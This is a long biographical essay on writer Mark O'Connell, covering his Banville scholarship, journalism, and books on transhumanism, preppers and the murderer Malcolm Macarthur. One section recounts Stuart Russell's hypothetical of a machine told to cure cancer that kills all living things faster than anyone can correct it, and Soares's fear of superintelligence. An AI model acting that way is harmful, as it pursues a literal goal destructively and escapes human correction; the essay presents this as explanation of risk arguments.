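# Mark O'Connell: from literary scholar to author of "To Be a Machine"

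## Who is Mark O'Connell, and how did he move from scholarship to journalism?

Mark O'Connell (born 1979) is an Irish writer of literary nonfiction, which is factual reporting that uses the techniques of the novel and the essay, often with the author as a character. He comes from Kilkenny, lives in Dublin, and has written three reported books and an academic study of the novelist John Banville. Readers interested in artificial intelligence mostly know him for his first reported book, *To Be a Machine* (2017), for which he spent time with people who hope to escape death through technology and with people who fear that a machine will kill everyone. The book won the Wellcome Book Prize in 2018, and in 2019 it became the first work of nonfiction to win the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature.

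Transhumanism, the book's main subject, is the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death, through technology. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017), an extract from the book that ran in Slate, O'Connell defines existential risk more narrowly as "the risk of absolute annihilation of the species". His definition excludes futures where people survive but lose control.

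For the same chapter, O'Connell went to Berkeley to interview Nate Soares, the new head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping a superintelligence from destroying its makers. He also met Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that most university AI courses use. Soares told him that fewer than ten people in the world then worked full time on AI safety, four of them in that building.

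Mark O'Connell trained in English literature. In 2017 he told The Irish Times that he was a layman on the subjects of "To Be a Machine", and he was apologetic even about calling himself a journalist.

### Trinity and the Banville book

O'Connell took all his degrees at Trinity College Dublin: a BA in English and Philosophy (2003), an MPhil in Anglo-Irish literature (2007) and a PhD in English (2011), according to the college's *Author Mark O’Connell awarded Rooney Prize for Irish Literature 2019* (2019). For his master's, he compared the Irish comic novelist Flann O'Brien with the Argentine short-story writer Jorge Luis Borges, according to the fullest profile of him, The Millions' *Mark O’Connell’s Intimate Portrait of a Murderer* (2023). Paul Delaney supervised his 281-page doctoral thesis, *Narcissism in the fiction of John Banville* (2010).

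He later reworked it as *John Banville's Narcissistic Fictions* (2013), published by the academic press Palgrave Macmillan. O'Connell begins by observing that Banville had written all his novels except *Doctor Copernicus* and *Kepler* as first-person confessions, in which a troubled man tries to explain himself to himself. Some of these narrators address a listener, such as "Clio" or "My Lord". O'Connell treats these listeners as stand-ins for the narrator, who answers only to himself.

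O'Connell reads these men through the idea of narcissism, though he concedes that nobody has settled what it is. He starts with Ovid's Narcissus, who falls in love with his own reflection and wastes away. In O'Connell's reading, Narcissus dies because he cannot take in the world outside himself, so his offence is a kind of negligence. O'Connell also draws on psychoanalysis. Sigmund Freud thought it normal for an infant not yet to tell itself apart from the world, but pathological for an adult to withdraw love from the world and turn it on the self. Annie Reich, writing in the 1950s, saw grandiosity as compensation for feeling worthless. O'Connell finds Reich's pattern in the imagery of Banville's narrators, who like to picture the self as a statue. One of them, an actor who breaks down on stage, compares the moment to a giant statue smashing into rubble.

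Freddie Montgomery, the murderer who narrates *The Book of Evidence*, is the character who matters most for O'Connell's later work. Banville based him on a real Dublin killer, Malcolm Macarthur. Montgomery decides that his unforgivable sin against the young woman he killed was that he "never imagined her vividly enough". O'Connell reads this as a repetition of Narcissus's crime, but adds that telling the story both indulges the narrator's self-absorption and is his one attempt to get beyond it. In the *Conclusion* (2013) to his own book, O'Connell extends the claim from the characters to the prose, which he finds so occupied with its own elegance and evasions that Banville's fiction forms "a radically self-enclosed body of work". He thinks this narrowness sharpens Banville's focus.

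The book's weak point is that its central term, narcissism, is too elastic. In his introduction, O'Connell rejects one psychiatrist's definition as too broad because it makes narcissism almost a synonym for psychoanalysis. Yet in a conversation for The Millions (2013), he told his colleague Lydia Kiesling much the same thing to explain why the forthcoming book's topic was less narrow than it sounded. Under such a loose definition, almost any self-absorbed narrator would qualify. The argument is strongest where he ties it to something specific, such as Montgomery's failure to imagine another person.

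O'Connell tends to describe his academic years as a bad fit. "I was a frustrated writer as a PhD student," he told The Millions in 2023. According to the profile, his examiners thought he was more interested in style and sentences than in communicating his argument. He also found comedy in the job. In *Working on John Banville*, a 2011 essay for The Millions, he described leaving the library for a sandwich and seeing Banville, the subject of his thesis, on the street in Dublin in a fedora and a large scarf. He would nod towards "the boss man" to point him out to his lunch companion.

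This self-portrait is probably too modest. According to the author's note for *John Banville's Narcissistic Fictions*, by 2013 he was teaching contemporary British and Irish fiction at Trinity and had published essays in five academic journals, including Studies in the Novel and Irish University Review. But he lacked a permanent post. He told The New York Review of Books that the job market for experts on Banville "was not what I had hoped it might be".

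O'Connell received a one-year postdoctoral fellowship from the Irish Research Council to turn his thesis into a book. *Mark O'Connell*, a biography from his Mexican publisher, Herder, dates the fellowship to 2011–12. He held it at the Trinity Long Room Hub, and it came with an office and a stipend. He told The New York Review of Books that the revision needed little work, so he "sort of pretended to be doing it" and spent most of the year writing essays and criticism for websites. The grant thus paid for much of his start as an essayist. When he returned to the Hub years later as a writing fellow, he told Trinity College Dublin that it had been "an important place for my development as a writer".

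### Mongrel

O'Connell had started in journalism before his doctorate. After his first degree he toured with a rock band and began writing for Mongrel, a free Dublin monthly that two recent graduates, Yousef Eldin and Sam Bungey, launched in October 2003. Neither had run a magazine before. In *Mongrel Mavericks*, a history that Totally Dublin published in 2018, ten years after the magazine closed, the founders and their contributors remember an office above a tattoo parlour and very little editorial control. They also remember turning down an offer from Vice, which wanted them to shut Mongrel and run Vice's Irish edition.

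Mongrel had advertisers because brands that wanted young Irish readers had few other places to advertise. Eldin told Fiona McCann, in *State of play*, that the magazine had a print run of 20,000 and more advertising money than ever when it closed in February 2008, after 38 issues. The founders stopped because they felt they had done what they set out to do.

Mongrel had enough money to send O'Connell to Arizona to write about Joe Arpaio, a sheriff notorious for his jails, whom Donald Trump later pardoned. "It wasn't like there was a lot of money," O'Connell told The Millions, but he said The Irish Times would never have paid for the trip. His interview with Arpaio also brought him to the attention of Fox News. Totally Dublin counts it among the episodes that might have landed Mongrel in trouble but instead brought it more coverage and advertisers.

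O'Connell calls Mongrel "a real crucible" for himself and many other writers. For the Arpaio assignment, he flew to the American West as an Irish writer with no particular standing, met someone whose views he found extreme, and wrote about the encounter. He would do much the same a decade later. Michael Freeman, who edited Mongrel in its last two years, also commissioned him to interview someone about transhumanism, a small job that had lasting consequences.

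### The Millions, Slate and the New Yorker's blog

By the time the magazine folded, O'Connell was back at Trinity, and he turned to writing about books online. He became a staff writer at The Millions, an American web magazine about books, and a books columnist at Slate. He also contributed regularly to Page-Turner, the New Yorker's books blog.

Festival of Writing and Ideas' *Mark O'Connell* describes him as "a books columnist for Slate, and a staff writer at The Millions", and Trinity News' *Transhumanism*, an interview from the time of the Rooney Prize, gives the same two titles. Some accounts of his career confuse the two posts and call him a Slate staff writer. Slate's archive page, *Recently by Mark O'Connell*, also fits a columnist. It lists 47 pieces, mostly book reviews, including ones on Don DeLillo, J. M. Coetzee, Kazuo Ishiguro and Martin Amis, with occasional pieces on wider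 subjects such as the history of people's fear of vaccines. His post at The Millions was less of an office job than "staff writer" suggests, and his colleague Kiesling remarked in 2013 that the two of them had never met.

O'Connell published his longer, more personal essays in the Dublin Review, a print quarterly. Its *Mark O’Connell* page lists three: one on his fears (moths, mice, flying), one on ten years in a gated housing estate, and one on "unboxing", online videos in which people film themselves opening new products. He told The Millions that the unboxing essay consumed him for a long time and that writing it became an excuse to watch the videos. The journal's editor, Brendan Barrington, pointed out that print suited the subject because online readers would keep leaving the essay to watch the videos. O'Connell added a footnote asking readers to wait until the end.

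In the same conversation, he said that he comes from a discipline that prizes a clear takeaway, but that he is the type of writer who finds out what he thinks "by blindly writing my way into it". Some years later he told Trinity News that he often still doesn't know what he thinks after he has finished. This matters for readers who want a position on AI from his books, because he seldom starts with one.

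### "Epic Fail"

*Epic Fail*, the essay that turned O'Connell's freelance work into a career in books, came out on January 17, 2013. It was The Millions' first ebook, which Publishers Weekly described as a 47-page essay on sale for $1.99. Some listings give July 2015, the date of a later Kindle edition, but the publisher's own page, The Millions' *Epic Fail* (2013), gives the original date.

In early 2012, C. Max Magee, the magazine's founder, asked O'Connell whether he had an idea for an ebook. O'Connell had been reading about Amanda McKittrick Ros, an Irish schoolteacher whom many readers around 1900 considered the worst novelist alive. He told The Rumpus (2013) that C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien became obsessed with her, and that people at Oxford competed to see who could read her aloud for longest without laughing. O'Connell had assumed that this sort of ironic fandom was recent, and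 Ros gave him an indirect way to write about the internet.

While he was finishing, O'Connell found a better opening online. In 2012 Cecilia Giménez, an 81-year-old parishioner in the Spanish town of Borja, tried to restore a flaking fresco of Christ in her church and left him looking like a monkey. The fresco became known around the world as "Monkey Jesus". More than 23,000 people signed a petition to keep it as she had left it, and tourists came to see it. Giménez took to her bed with an anxiety attack. O'Connell tells the story in the first chapter, which Magee published with his announcement of the series, *Introducing The Millions Originals and An Excerpt of Our First eBook*.

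O'Connell argues that people relish "a particular misalignment of confidence and competence" in botched work, so they need to see somebody who thought they could do it. He suspects that the same fresco by an anonymous prankster would have interested far fewer people. He also argues that people who spend their days curating an image of themselves online are sick of their own self-consciousness. A person with none strikes them as authentic, and they venerate and mock that person at the same time. But people laughing at a song can easily start laughing at the singer. O'Connell's extreme example is Rebecca Black, the very young singer of the pop song "Friday". He told The Rumpus that people were ridiculing Black far more than the song.

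O'Connell builds this argument from well-chosen cases but offers no evidence about what audiences feel. One of his own examples also fits it poorly, because the Oxford reading game needed only Ros's sentences and nobody had to see her. He is more convincing on what changed between her time and Black's. As a teenager he loved a terrible album by an amateur rapper who called himself The Executioner, and one day he made a prank call to the man. He is still ashamed of it. To go from enjoying the record to tormenting its maker, he had to pick up a telephone, and he knew he was crossing a line. He told The Rumpus that on social media this line has more or less gone.

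O'Connell criticizes the online crowd for much the same fault he had found in Freddie Montgomery, a failure to imagine other people vividly enough. He includes himself in the criticism, and he admitted to The Rumpus that a funny essay about the cruelty of laughing at people risks hypocrisy. In the same interview, he worried that the steady supply of things to be amused or enraged by online left him feeling "nothing at all", and he thought the numbness might spread to politics. This is an early sign of the distrust of technology that runs through his later work.

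*Epic Fail* caught the attention of Molly Atlas, a literary agent. O'Connell brought Atlas several book ideas that he now calls unworkable, and Atlas would politely suggest saving them for his second or third book. In an early conversation, he mentioned the piece on transhumanism he had written for Mongrel years before. He told The Millions that this conversation led to his first book deal.

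## How did he come to write about transhumanism and AI risk?

O'Connell stumbled across transhumanism on a website and wrote a short article about it for Mongrel. He reread the article while working on *To Be a Machine* and, in The Ringer's *Mark O'Connell's Journey Among the Immortalists*, called it "a frivolous, crappy piece". In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he dated it to 10 or 12 years earlier. In Gaffney's *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk* (2017), he said seven or eight, which cannot be right because Mongrel closed in February 2008. Michael Freeman, who commissioned the article, edited the magazine only in its last two years, so the piece most likely dates from 2006 or 2007.

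Around that time, Steve Coll, a staff writer at the New Yorker, told O'Connell a story that stayed with him. It was about a Silicon Valley party full of people who had joined Google at the start and were enormously rich by their early thirties. They were wondering what to do next, and they all said, in one way or another, that they wanted to stay alive long enough to spend the money.

O'Connell told Henderson in *The best books on Transhumanism* that he did not think of transhumanism as a serious subject for himself until his first child was born. The birth was hard, the baby was tiny, and O'Connell became preoccupied with how easily people die. In the opening pages of *To Be a Machine*, his wife says that if she had known how much she would love their son, she is not sure she would have had him. O'Connell found that he shared the transhumanists' starting point, that death is unacceptable,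 but not their confidence that anyone could fix it.

Even after his agent, Molly Atlas, helped him turn the idea into a book deal, O'Connell doubted that he was the person to write it. He told Literary Hub's *Meet Baillie Gifford Prize Finalist Mark O’Connell* that his ignorance of science was the greatest hurdle. He eventually decided that an outsider with a literary education might see things that an insider would miss, and he has described his ignorance to several interviewers as "a feature rather than a bug". It was still a handicap, and he admitted to The Millions that he could sense when a claim was mad but lacked the skills to refute the argument.

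### On the road with the immortalists

The book took him two or three years. He travelled mostly in the United States and wrote it in the first person, as a sceptic who would have liked to be converted. "It just never transpired," he told Roy (2018) in *Irish author Mark O'Connell enters the weird world of real-life cyber-humans*. He considered having a chip implanted to liven up the story but decided it would be a stunt.

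His first reporting trip was to a conference on transhumanism and religion in Piedmont, California. Hardly anyone came, because most transhumanists want nothing to do with religion. That evening, in a veterans' hall, he sat through a service of Terasem, a small transhumanist faith, and understood none of it.

He also made an early visit to the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, which stores the dead in liquid nitrogen in the hope of one day reviving them. Its chief executive, Max More, showed him round. O'Connell told The Irish Times that Alcor charged $80,000 for a head and $200,000 for a whole body, and that it was in a business park beside a shop called Big D Floor Covering Supplies. He compares the sales pitch to Pascal's wager, since customers might not be revived but people who don't sign up certainly won't be.

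Other people he met wanted to leave the body behind. Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a good future in which people run as software. In San Francisco, Randal Koene was working towards copying a brain's activity onto a computer. According to *Lives of the Immortalists*, The New Atlantis' review of the book, Koene reasons that a piece of music is the same on a CD or as an MP3, so a mind might also survive a change of medium.

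Near Pittsburgh, O'Connell stayed with a group of "grinders", who put electronics under their own skin. Their leader, Tim Cannon, had carried a device the size of a mobile phone in his arm. It sent his temperature to a laptop, which turned up the heating when he was cold. O'Connell wondered why Cannon didn't just get up and do it himself.

In the book's last big scene, which is also its best known, O'Connell rode with Zoltan Istvan, who was running for president in 2016 on a promise to defeat death and touring the country in an old camper van he had converted to look like a coffin. Also on board was Roen Horn, a young volunteer who avoided alcohol and sex so as not to endanger his chance of living for ever. Istvan had caused offence by suggesting that Los Angeles should spend its wheelchair-access money on robotic exoskeletons instead. O'Connell thought Istvan did not understand why disabled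 people objected, since in transhumanist terms everybody with a human body needs fixing.

Some of the most prominent people O'Connell approached were unavailable. Peter Thiel, the investor whose money he kept coming across, and Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Terasem, never replied. Ray Kurzweil of Google declined. O'Connell told The Ringer that he was always more interested in less prominent people anyway.

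### What Soares and Russell told him

Kurzweil is the main proponent of the singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence exceeds human understanding and, in his version, merges with human minds. He expects it in 2045. O'Connell never wanted the singularity, but he was drawn to the opposite prediction, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He writes in the extract published by Slate that this suited his "fatalistic disposition". He was also curious about the people issuing the warnings, who included Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Thiel, all of whom had made their fortunes from technology.

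Few AI researchers agreed with them at the time. The New Yorker's profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, reported that many prominent researchers found his warnings implausible or a distraction, partly because AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. O'Connell saw these limits himself at a robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where the crowd laughed as the machines toppled over.

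O'Connell's interview with Nate Soares probably took place in 2015, the year Soares became executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. Soares began with the benefits, saying that a machine better than people at research would take over all further research and might solve in days problems that had held scientists up for centuries. But people would no longer be able to follow what it was doing, much as a chimpanzee cannot predict what humans will do next. Soares uses "singularity" to mean only a point beyond which nobody can expect to see. He feared that such a machine would treat human beings as raw material for its own project, and he expected to die that way. He had some hope that the field would recognise the danger as progress became visible. Without people pressing the case, he said, "the default path is surely doom".

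O'Connell kept thinking about Soares's phrase "default path". He took it for a programming term and concluded that Soares was describing exactly the apocalypse a programmer would imagine, in which the world runs on commands and ends because of a faulty one. The phrase is weak evidence for that conclusion, since Soares may only have meant what happens if nobody intervenes, which is how an economist or a doctor might use "default".

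Stuart Russell gave O'Connell a more detailed argument. He had him read a 1960 passage by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener warned that if we set a machine going and cannot interfere in time, we should be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who wanted to be able to turn things into gold but asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, which included his food and his child.

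Russell's modern version concerns cancer, and it is worth going through slowly.

1. Someone tells an extremely capable machine to eliminate cancer for good. The person means that patients should get well and carry on living, but doesn't say so, because no human listener would need to be told.
2. The machine looks for the most reliable way to reach the goal as stated. It has no reason to rule out a plan merely because people would find it monstrous, since nobody has made that part of the goal.
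3. Cancer is uncontrolled cell division, so it can occur only in living things. Curing every case is difficult, and new cases would keep appearing. If there are no living things in which cancer could occur, there will never be another case.
4. The machine therefore kills them all. It acts too fast for anyone to correct the instruction, which is the situation Wiener described.
5. By its own measure it has succeeded. At no point did it hate anyone, rebel or change its goal.

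Adding "and don't kill anybody" rules out this plan but not the next one, which might keep every patient alive in a permanent coma. Russell argues that people cannot easily write down everything they care about, and that each omission becomes more harmful as machines become more powerful. Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips illustrates the same problem.

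A machine clever enough to end cancer might well know what the person meant. But it could still act on the goal it was given, because knowing what people want is different from being built to pursue it. A critic would do better to question two other assumptions in the example, that engineers would give a machine one fixed goal to pursue regardless of the harm, and that it would have the means to act on the whole world before anyone stopped it.

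In the extract, O'Connell doesn't dispute any step in Russell's argument, and he describes swinging between two moods. At times the idea seemed to him "a narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control", in which programmers decide the fate of the species. (He had written his doctorate on narcissism.) At other times he thought he was the deluded one and Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right". The idea felt mythologically true to him, because people have always built ingenious devices and destroyed things.

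Neither mood is an assessment of the risk. Some programmers may enjoy feeling important, but they could still be right about the danger, and a prediction does not become more likely because it resembles a myth. O'Connell is sharper about how the researchers present themselves. Russell and others complained to him that journalists sensationalised their work. In a passage that the Los Angeles Review of Books quotes, he replies that it is hard to exaggerate the possible destruction of the human race.

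In interviews, he expanded on the first of his two reactions. He told Gaffney that in both the hopeful story and the fearful one, only technologists can save the world, so the fear is an extension of Silicon Valley's usual boasting. He gave Vice a fair summary of the cancer example, stressing that it involves no malice. He then said he could hardly get round to worrying about the worst case because the best case, an eternity as a disembodied mind, already seemed "completely hellish". He found climate change more frightening, and the AI danger he took most personally was the threat to his son's job prospects.

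O'Connell also disliked the way some of his subjects weighed the interests of people not yet born. He told Penguin Random House, his American publisher, that he found it hard to care about people who will be born in a hundred years as much as about people suffering now, and admitted that this might be "morally a bit dubious". But Soares's fear did not depend on future generations, because he thought AI would kill him and everyone else then alive.

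The book's design may have blurred this difference. Russell tells the cancer story to make people think ahead, but Nicole Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, takes it as a good illustration of transhumanists' failure to think about the future. Her mistake is easy to make because the chapter appears in a book that also covers people who freeze heads.

### People as machines

O'Connell argues that transhumanists have confused people with machines. Many of them are programmers who spend their lives around computers, and he thinks they have come to identify with the machines. He told Penguin Random House that wanting to be a better machine makes perfect sense if you already think of yourself as one. He kept hearing the slogan "optimized for intelligence", and he objects that it makes intelligence the highest value in the universe while reducing it to computing power.

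He supports this with history from a paper by the computer scientist John Daugman. People have long explained themselves through the best technology of their day, and the idea of the mind as software is the latest example. His earlier examples, in a passage reprinted in Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists*, include the pumps and fountains behind ancient theories of the humours, Renaissance clockwork, and the steam pressure in Freud's account of the unconscious.

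This is a good reason for caution, but it cannot show that the latest comparison is wrong. O'Connell partly conceded this when he told The Millions that all our ideas of ourselves are metaphors and that the computer is "as good as any". A neuroscientist gave him more direct evidence against the comparison, telling him that a brain is more like a shoal of fish than a store of data. Brains also keep reorganising themselves in response to experience, so it is unclear what a copy would be a copy of.

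He also finds a paradox in mind uploading. Its supporters believe that the mind is purely physical, yet they want to separate it from the physical brain. In Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017), Matthew Parkinson-Bennett calls this the central contradiction of transhumanist thought. Koene's comparison with music offers an answer, since an MP3 is as physical as a CD. On that view, an uploaded mind would always run on something physical. Koene would still have to show that the copy is the same person, not just someone with the same memories.

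O'Connell and Cannon disagreed about bodies. O'Connell told the grinders that his love for his son was largely a bodily experience, of small bones and a soft neck, "a mammalian phenomenon". Cannon said he knew the feeling but was not attached to any part of his body. He thinks people go wrong by "anthropomorphizing themselves". Neither man could persuade the other. O'Connell found himself pushed into defending death, and he asked Istvan whether life gets its meaning from ending. Transhumanists call this attitude "deathist". Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, thinks it excuses an enormous daily loss of life, and O'Connell admits he found this hard to answer.

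He calls their way of thinking "magical rationalism", because each step seemed logical but the conclusion seemed insane. It reminded him of Flann O'Brien's novel *The Third Policeman*, in which men who cycle too much exchange molecules with their bicycles until they become partly bicycle.

### Is transhumanism a religion?

O'Connell finds old religious hopes in the technical language of transhumanism. He mainly compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, early Christian heretics who believed that a lesser, evil god had made the human body and that the spirit must escape it. He regards Kurzweil, who hopes to turn the whole universe into a computer, as a religious mystic. But he told Henderson that he does not consider transhumanism a religion, since it has no real god or formal worship.

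The transhumanists he met hated the comparison with religion. Those who accepted it in part told him that the crucial difference was that technology might actually deliver what religion had only promised. One reader of the Mockingbird article commented that much of what we call transhumanism will simply be "health care" in the 22nd century. This is a serious answer, because two projects can share the wish to avoid death, as religion and heart surgery do, without being the same. Clark raises a similar objection. The promise of immortality is the only likeness that convinced her, and the rest struck her as a pretext for O'Connell to show his knowledge of the Western canon. She sees a better parallel in the faith that both demand in something unproven. This parallel fits Alcor and the 2045 date well but fits Russell badly, since he was asking for precautions and promised nobody salvation.

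The comparison does explain why the ideas appeal. When O'Connell's small son became upset about death, the boy's mother calmed him by saying that his father was writing a book about people trying to solve it, so perhaps nobody would have to die by the time he grew up.

### Reception

Reviewers disagreed most about whether O'Connell had been fair. Clark thought O'Connell's subjects came across as caricatures and that he had made all transhumanists look like extremists. Rob Doyle, in the Irish literary magazine The Stinging Fly, was at first a little disappointed to find fairly conventional journalism, but he thought O'Connell's empathy kept the book from being a parade of eccentrics. Olga Rachello, in The New Atlantis, called it "a deeply honest book", though she wanted more about workers whom machines had already replaced. Parkinson-Bennett wanted O'Connell to examine the ethics more deeply.

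The American publisher sent a copy of *To Be a Machine* to everyone O'Connell had written about, and he told Roy that those who replied were generally positive. Istvan was delighted and praised the research in an Amazon review. His praise is weak evidence that the book is fair, because he welcomed almost any publicity. One reader, a London barrister who had never heard of transhumanism, had a chip implanted in her hand after finishing the book, a reaction O'Connell had not intended.

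In 2017 the book was shortlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize, Britain's main award for nonfiction, and for the Royal Society's science book prize. The science shortlisting was surprising, given how worried O'Connell was about his science. He won the Wellcome and Rooney prizes over the next two years.

In 2020 the theatre company Dead Centre adapted the book for the stage, with Jack Gleeson, who had played King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, as O'Connell. Because of the pandemic, the audience watched from home. They had filmed their faces beforehand, and Gleeson performed to rows of tablets that played the recordings.

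## What did he write after "To Be a Machine"?

O'Connell published his second reported book, *Notes from an Apocalypse*, in April 2020, when the pandemic had already closed the bookshops. It is about people who expect civilisation to collapse and are preparing for it. According to Szalai's *End runs in End Times* (2020), he began it about four years earlier, when he was so obsessed with the future that he could not imagine there being one. In a Paris Review interview, *How to Survive the End of the World* (2020), he said that reading about "preppers", who stockpile supplies for a catastrophe, gave shape to his "formless obsessions and anxieties".

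### "Notes from an Apocalypse"

O'Connell again did his research in person. He toured a former military base in South Dakota where the property developer Robert Vicino was selling bunkers. He took a sightseeing trip to the Chernobyl exclusion zone and joined a wilderness retreat in the Scottish Highlands with the Dark Mountain Project, an environmentalist group. He went to New Zealand, where Peter Thiel and other very rich people had acquired land or citizenship as insurance against collapse. He had written about Thiel's interest in the country for The Guardian in 2018, tracing it to *The Sovereign Individual*, a libertarian tract that predicts the end of liberal democracies.

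At a Mars Society convention in Los Angeles, he found a pastor and "a lot of crypto people". Some attendees spoke fondly of white settlers, according to Publishers Weekly's *Notes from an Apocalypse*. He later said in The Irish Times' *Ready for launch* (2025) that plans to colonise Mars are a symptom of a capitalism that can go no further. In his view, the colonists want to found America again from year zero without the mistakes, "like democracy, votes for women, all that stuff".

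His conclusion about people who plan their escape is therefore mostly political. He thinks their preparations show more about what they dislike in society now than about what is likely to happen to it. This is persuasive about their motives, but people with ugly motives can still be right about the danger. O'Connell also admits to using the most famous of these people as symbols, telling The Paris Review that Thiel and Elon Musk "function a bit like characters" who let him say what he wants about capitalism. That approach suits an essay but is a poor way to find out what Thiel thinks.

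Lauren Oyler, who reviewed the book for The Guardian, disliked its "high-flown language" and its narrative style. Publishers Weekly quotes a line that gives some idea of the problem, in which O'Connell describes his ecological footprint "as broad and deep and indelible as my guilt". The line is elegant, but it shifts the focus from his carbon emissions to his feelings about them.

He did change his mind while writing. He started in despair, and then his daughter was born. By the end he saw pessimism as "a luxury" from when he was younger and had less at stake. In the last scene he reads his wife a news story about the collapse of insect populations, and the baby blows a raspberry at him. Having a child gives him a reason to want a good future but doesn't make one more likely, and he calls the hope in the book "extremely fragile".

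O'Connell had finished *Notes from an Apocalypse* before anyone had heard of COVID-19, but he opened his own box of copies in plastic gloves. When a critic compared him to Noah, he said he was more like a neighbour who had seen what Noah was up to and got a book deal. Outside magazine recommended the book in *‘Notes from an Apocalypse’ Is the Perfect Pandemic Read*, and the reviewer for the Washington Examiner's *Prep school* read it in bed with what was probably the virus. *The Privilege of Anxiety* (2020), in The Rumpus, took up O'Connell's point that "apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling and applied it to the weaknesses the pandemic was exposing.

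The preppers now looked less foolish. O'Connell granted that they had been right about some things, though anyone who always predicts catastrophe will eventually be right. But he was writing in a Dublin park while his daughter slept in her buggy, and he saw no sign of people reverting to savagery. What he saw in one park in the first week of April was limited evidence, but the general breakdown that preppers had armed themselves against never came.

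The timing may not have helped the book. He told Harrison (2023), in an interview for the Irish journal Tolka, that people often said they wanted to read it but were scared to. Many who did read it found it reassuring, which he had not intended.

### "A Thread of Violence"

O'Connell also found his next subject during lockdown. Dublin was so empty that he began walking around it, hoping to run into Malcolm Macarthur, the model for Banville's Freddie Montgomery.

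In the summer of 1982 Macarthur murdered two strangers, both aged 27. Bridie Gargan was training to be a nurse at Dublin's Richmond Hospital, and Donal Dunne was a farmer in County Offaly. Macarthur came from a landowning family, had spent almost all of a large inheritance and did not want to work. He decided to rob a bank, and needed a car and a gun to do it. He attacked Gargan while stealing her car in the Phoenix Park, and she died several days later. He then answered an advertisement for a shotgun that Dunne was selling, and shot him with it. Police caught him at the home of Patrick Connolly, the attorney general, who did not know that his guest was a fugitive. The scandal almost brought down the government. Macarthur pleaded guilty, so no court heard the evidence, and he spent 30 years in prison.

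O'Connell's grandmother lived in the flat next door to Connolly's, and O'Connell had known the story since he was a child. When he finally spotted Macarthur in the street, O'Connell gave him a handwritten note, one of his own books and a copy of The New York Review of Books containing an article he had written. Other journalists had offered Macarthur money, but O'Connell won him over by appealing to his vanity, since Macarthur regards himself as a "private scholar".

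O'Connell interviewed him on and off for nearly two years, mostly in Macarthur's flat. On the first visit, in autumn 2020, he found the television and a bookshelf wrapped in black bin liners, according to Prospect's *About as good as true crime gets* (2023). Macarthur had agreed to discuss his life but not the details of the crimes, because that could breach his parole and send him back to prison. He does not seem to have kept strictly to this, because the book quotes him a good deal on the crimes. He speaks of "a financial problem" and "the violent episode", and slips into the passive voice or the third person.

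According to The Millions, the interviews settled into a pattern. O'Connell would mention a detail from the newspapers, and Macarthur would say it was false and tell the story differently. O'Connell would then check the police records, which included Macarthur's 1982 statement, and find another version. When he took this back to the flat, Macarthur would insist that his current account was true, and he seemed to believe it.

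In the strangest case, Macarthur recalled a newspaper columnist's claim that he had dismissed the crowd outside the court by thinking "it was one of theirs that I killed". O'Connell thought the column sounded oddly familiar and searched for it, but no columnist had written it. As The Irish Times (2023) explains, the line is Montgomery's, from the novel *The Book of Evidence*. Macarthur had mistaken a novelist's invention about him for a columnist's claim, and he resented the press for it.

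O'Connell spent years on a doctorate about Banville before he spoke to Macarthur. He told The Millions that the real Macarthur was "completely confused and enmeshed" in his mind with Banville's fictional version. In the book, he compares Macarthur to characters in Dostoevsky and Camus until a friend, Katie, tells him to stop.

Montgomery had also given O'Connell a misleading idea of what a murderer might say. In the novel, Montgomery recognises that he failed to imagine the woman he killed. O'Connell hoped for something similar from Macarthur, and *A lurid fascination* (Wilson, 2023) quotes him as writing that he wanted to see Macarthur "tremble in terror and awe". The police file could expose Macarthur's contradictions, but O'Connell never saw the remorse he hoped for. Macarthur told him that he could begin to understand his own motives only by seeing himself as a character in a story. He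 still holds that Gargan was "unresponsive" in the car, which O'Connell considers appalling.

Macarthur and O'Connell also disagree over the book's title. Totally Dublin's *Book Review* (2023) recounts that Macarthur, when asked about his childhood, prepared a statement saying there was never "a thread of violence" leading up to 1982. He was angry when he learned that O'Connell had used the phrase as the title.

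### Should a murderer get a hearing?

Some people thought O'Connell should not have written the book. When he and Banville discussed it at a festival, audience members began shouting questions within 15 minutes. The Irish Times (2023) called the book "essentially a collaboration", in which O'Connell got his subject and Macarthur got a chance to correct the headlines. O'Connell himself found it "morally queasy" to have to get so close to Macarthur.

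O'Connell answers that condemning Macarthur would be easy and would teach nobody anything. "You have to try to understand," he told Harrison, even if complete understanding is impossible. He does not think a writer's job is "to reflect the reader's morality back at them". He says he could never write about a killer like Peter Sutcliffe, but that Macarthur is different because he took no pleasure in what he did.

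This is a good defence of listening to Macarthur, but it does less to explain why the book conveys so little of Gargan and Dunne. O'Connell says that little information about them is available and that their families no longer speak publicly about the murders, a decision he respects. He also says that leaving their stories out felt right aesthetically, which is a weaker reason. The result is uncomfortable, given what he had written about Montgomery. But inventing their inner lives without the families' help would have been worse, and O'Connell at least acknowledges the problem. He told Harrison that nonfiction writers know the "almost gleeful sense of having struck gold", and that he wrote about his own excitement to expose it.

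At the Irish Book Awards in 2023 the book won the prize for nonfiction, and it made the shortlist for the Writers' Prize the following year. Banville called it "a masterly work" in a comment Penguin Random House uses to promote it.

### What carries over

O'Connell told Harrison he had no idea what linked his three books, then noticed that all of them begin with his son. The fear of death that started the first book becomes a fear for his children's future in the second. In the third, that fear intrudes on bedtime. He is lying beside his daughter while she looks at her baby pictures on his phone when Macarthur calls and his name replaces the pictures.

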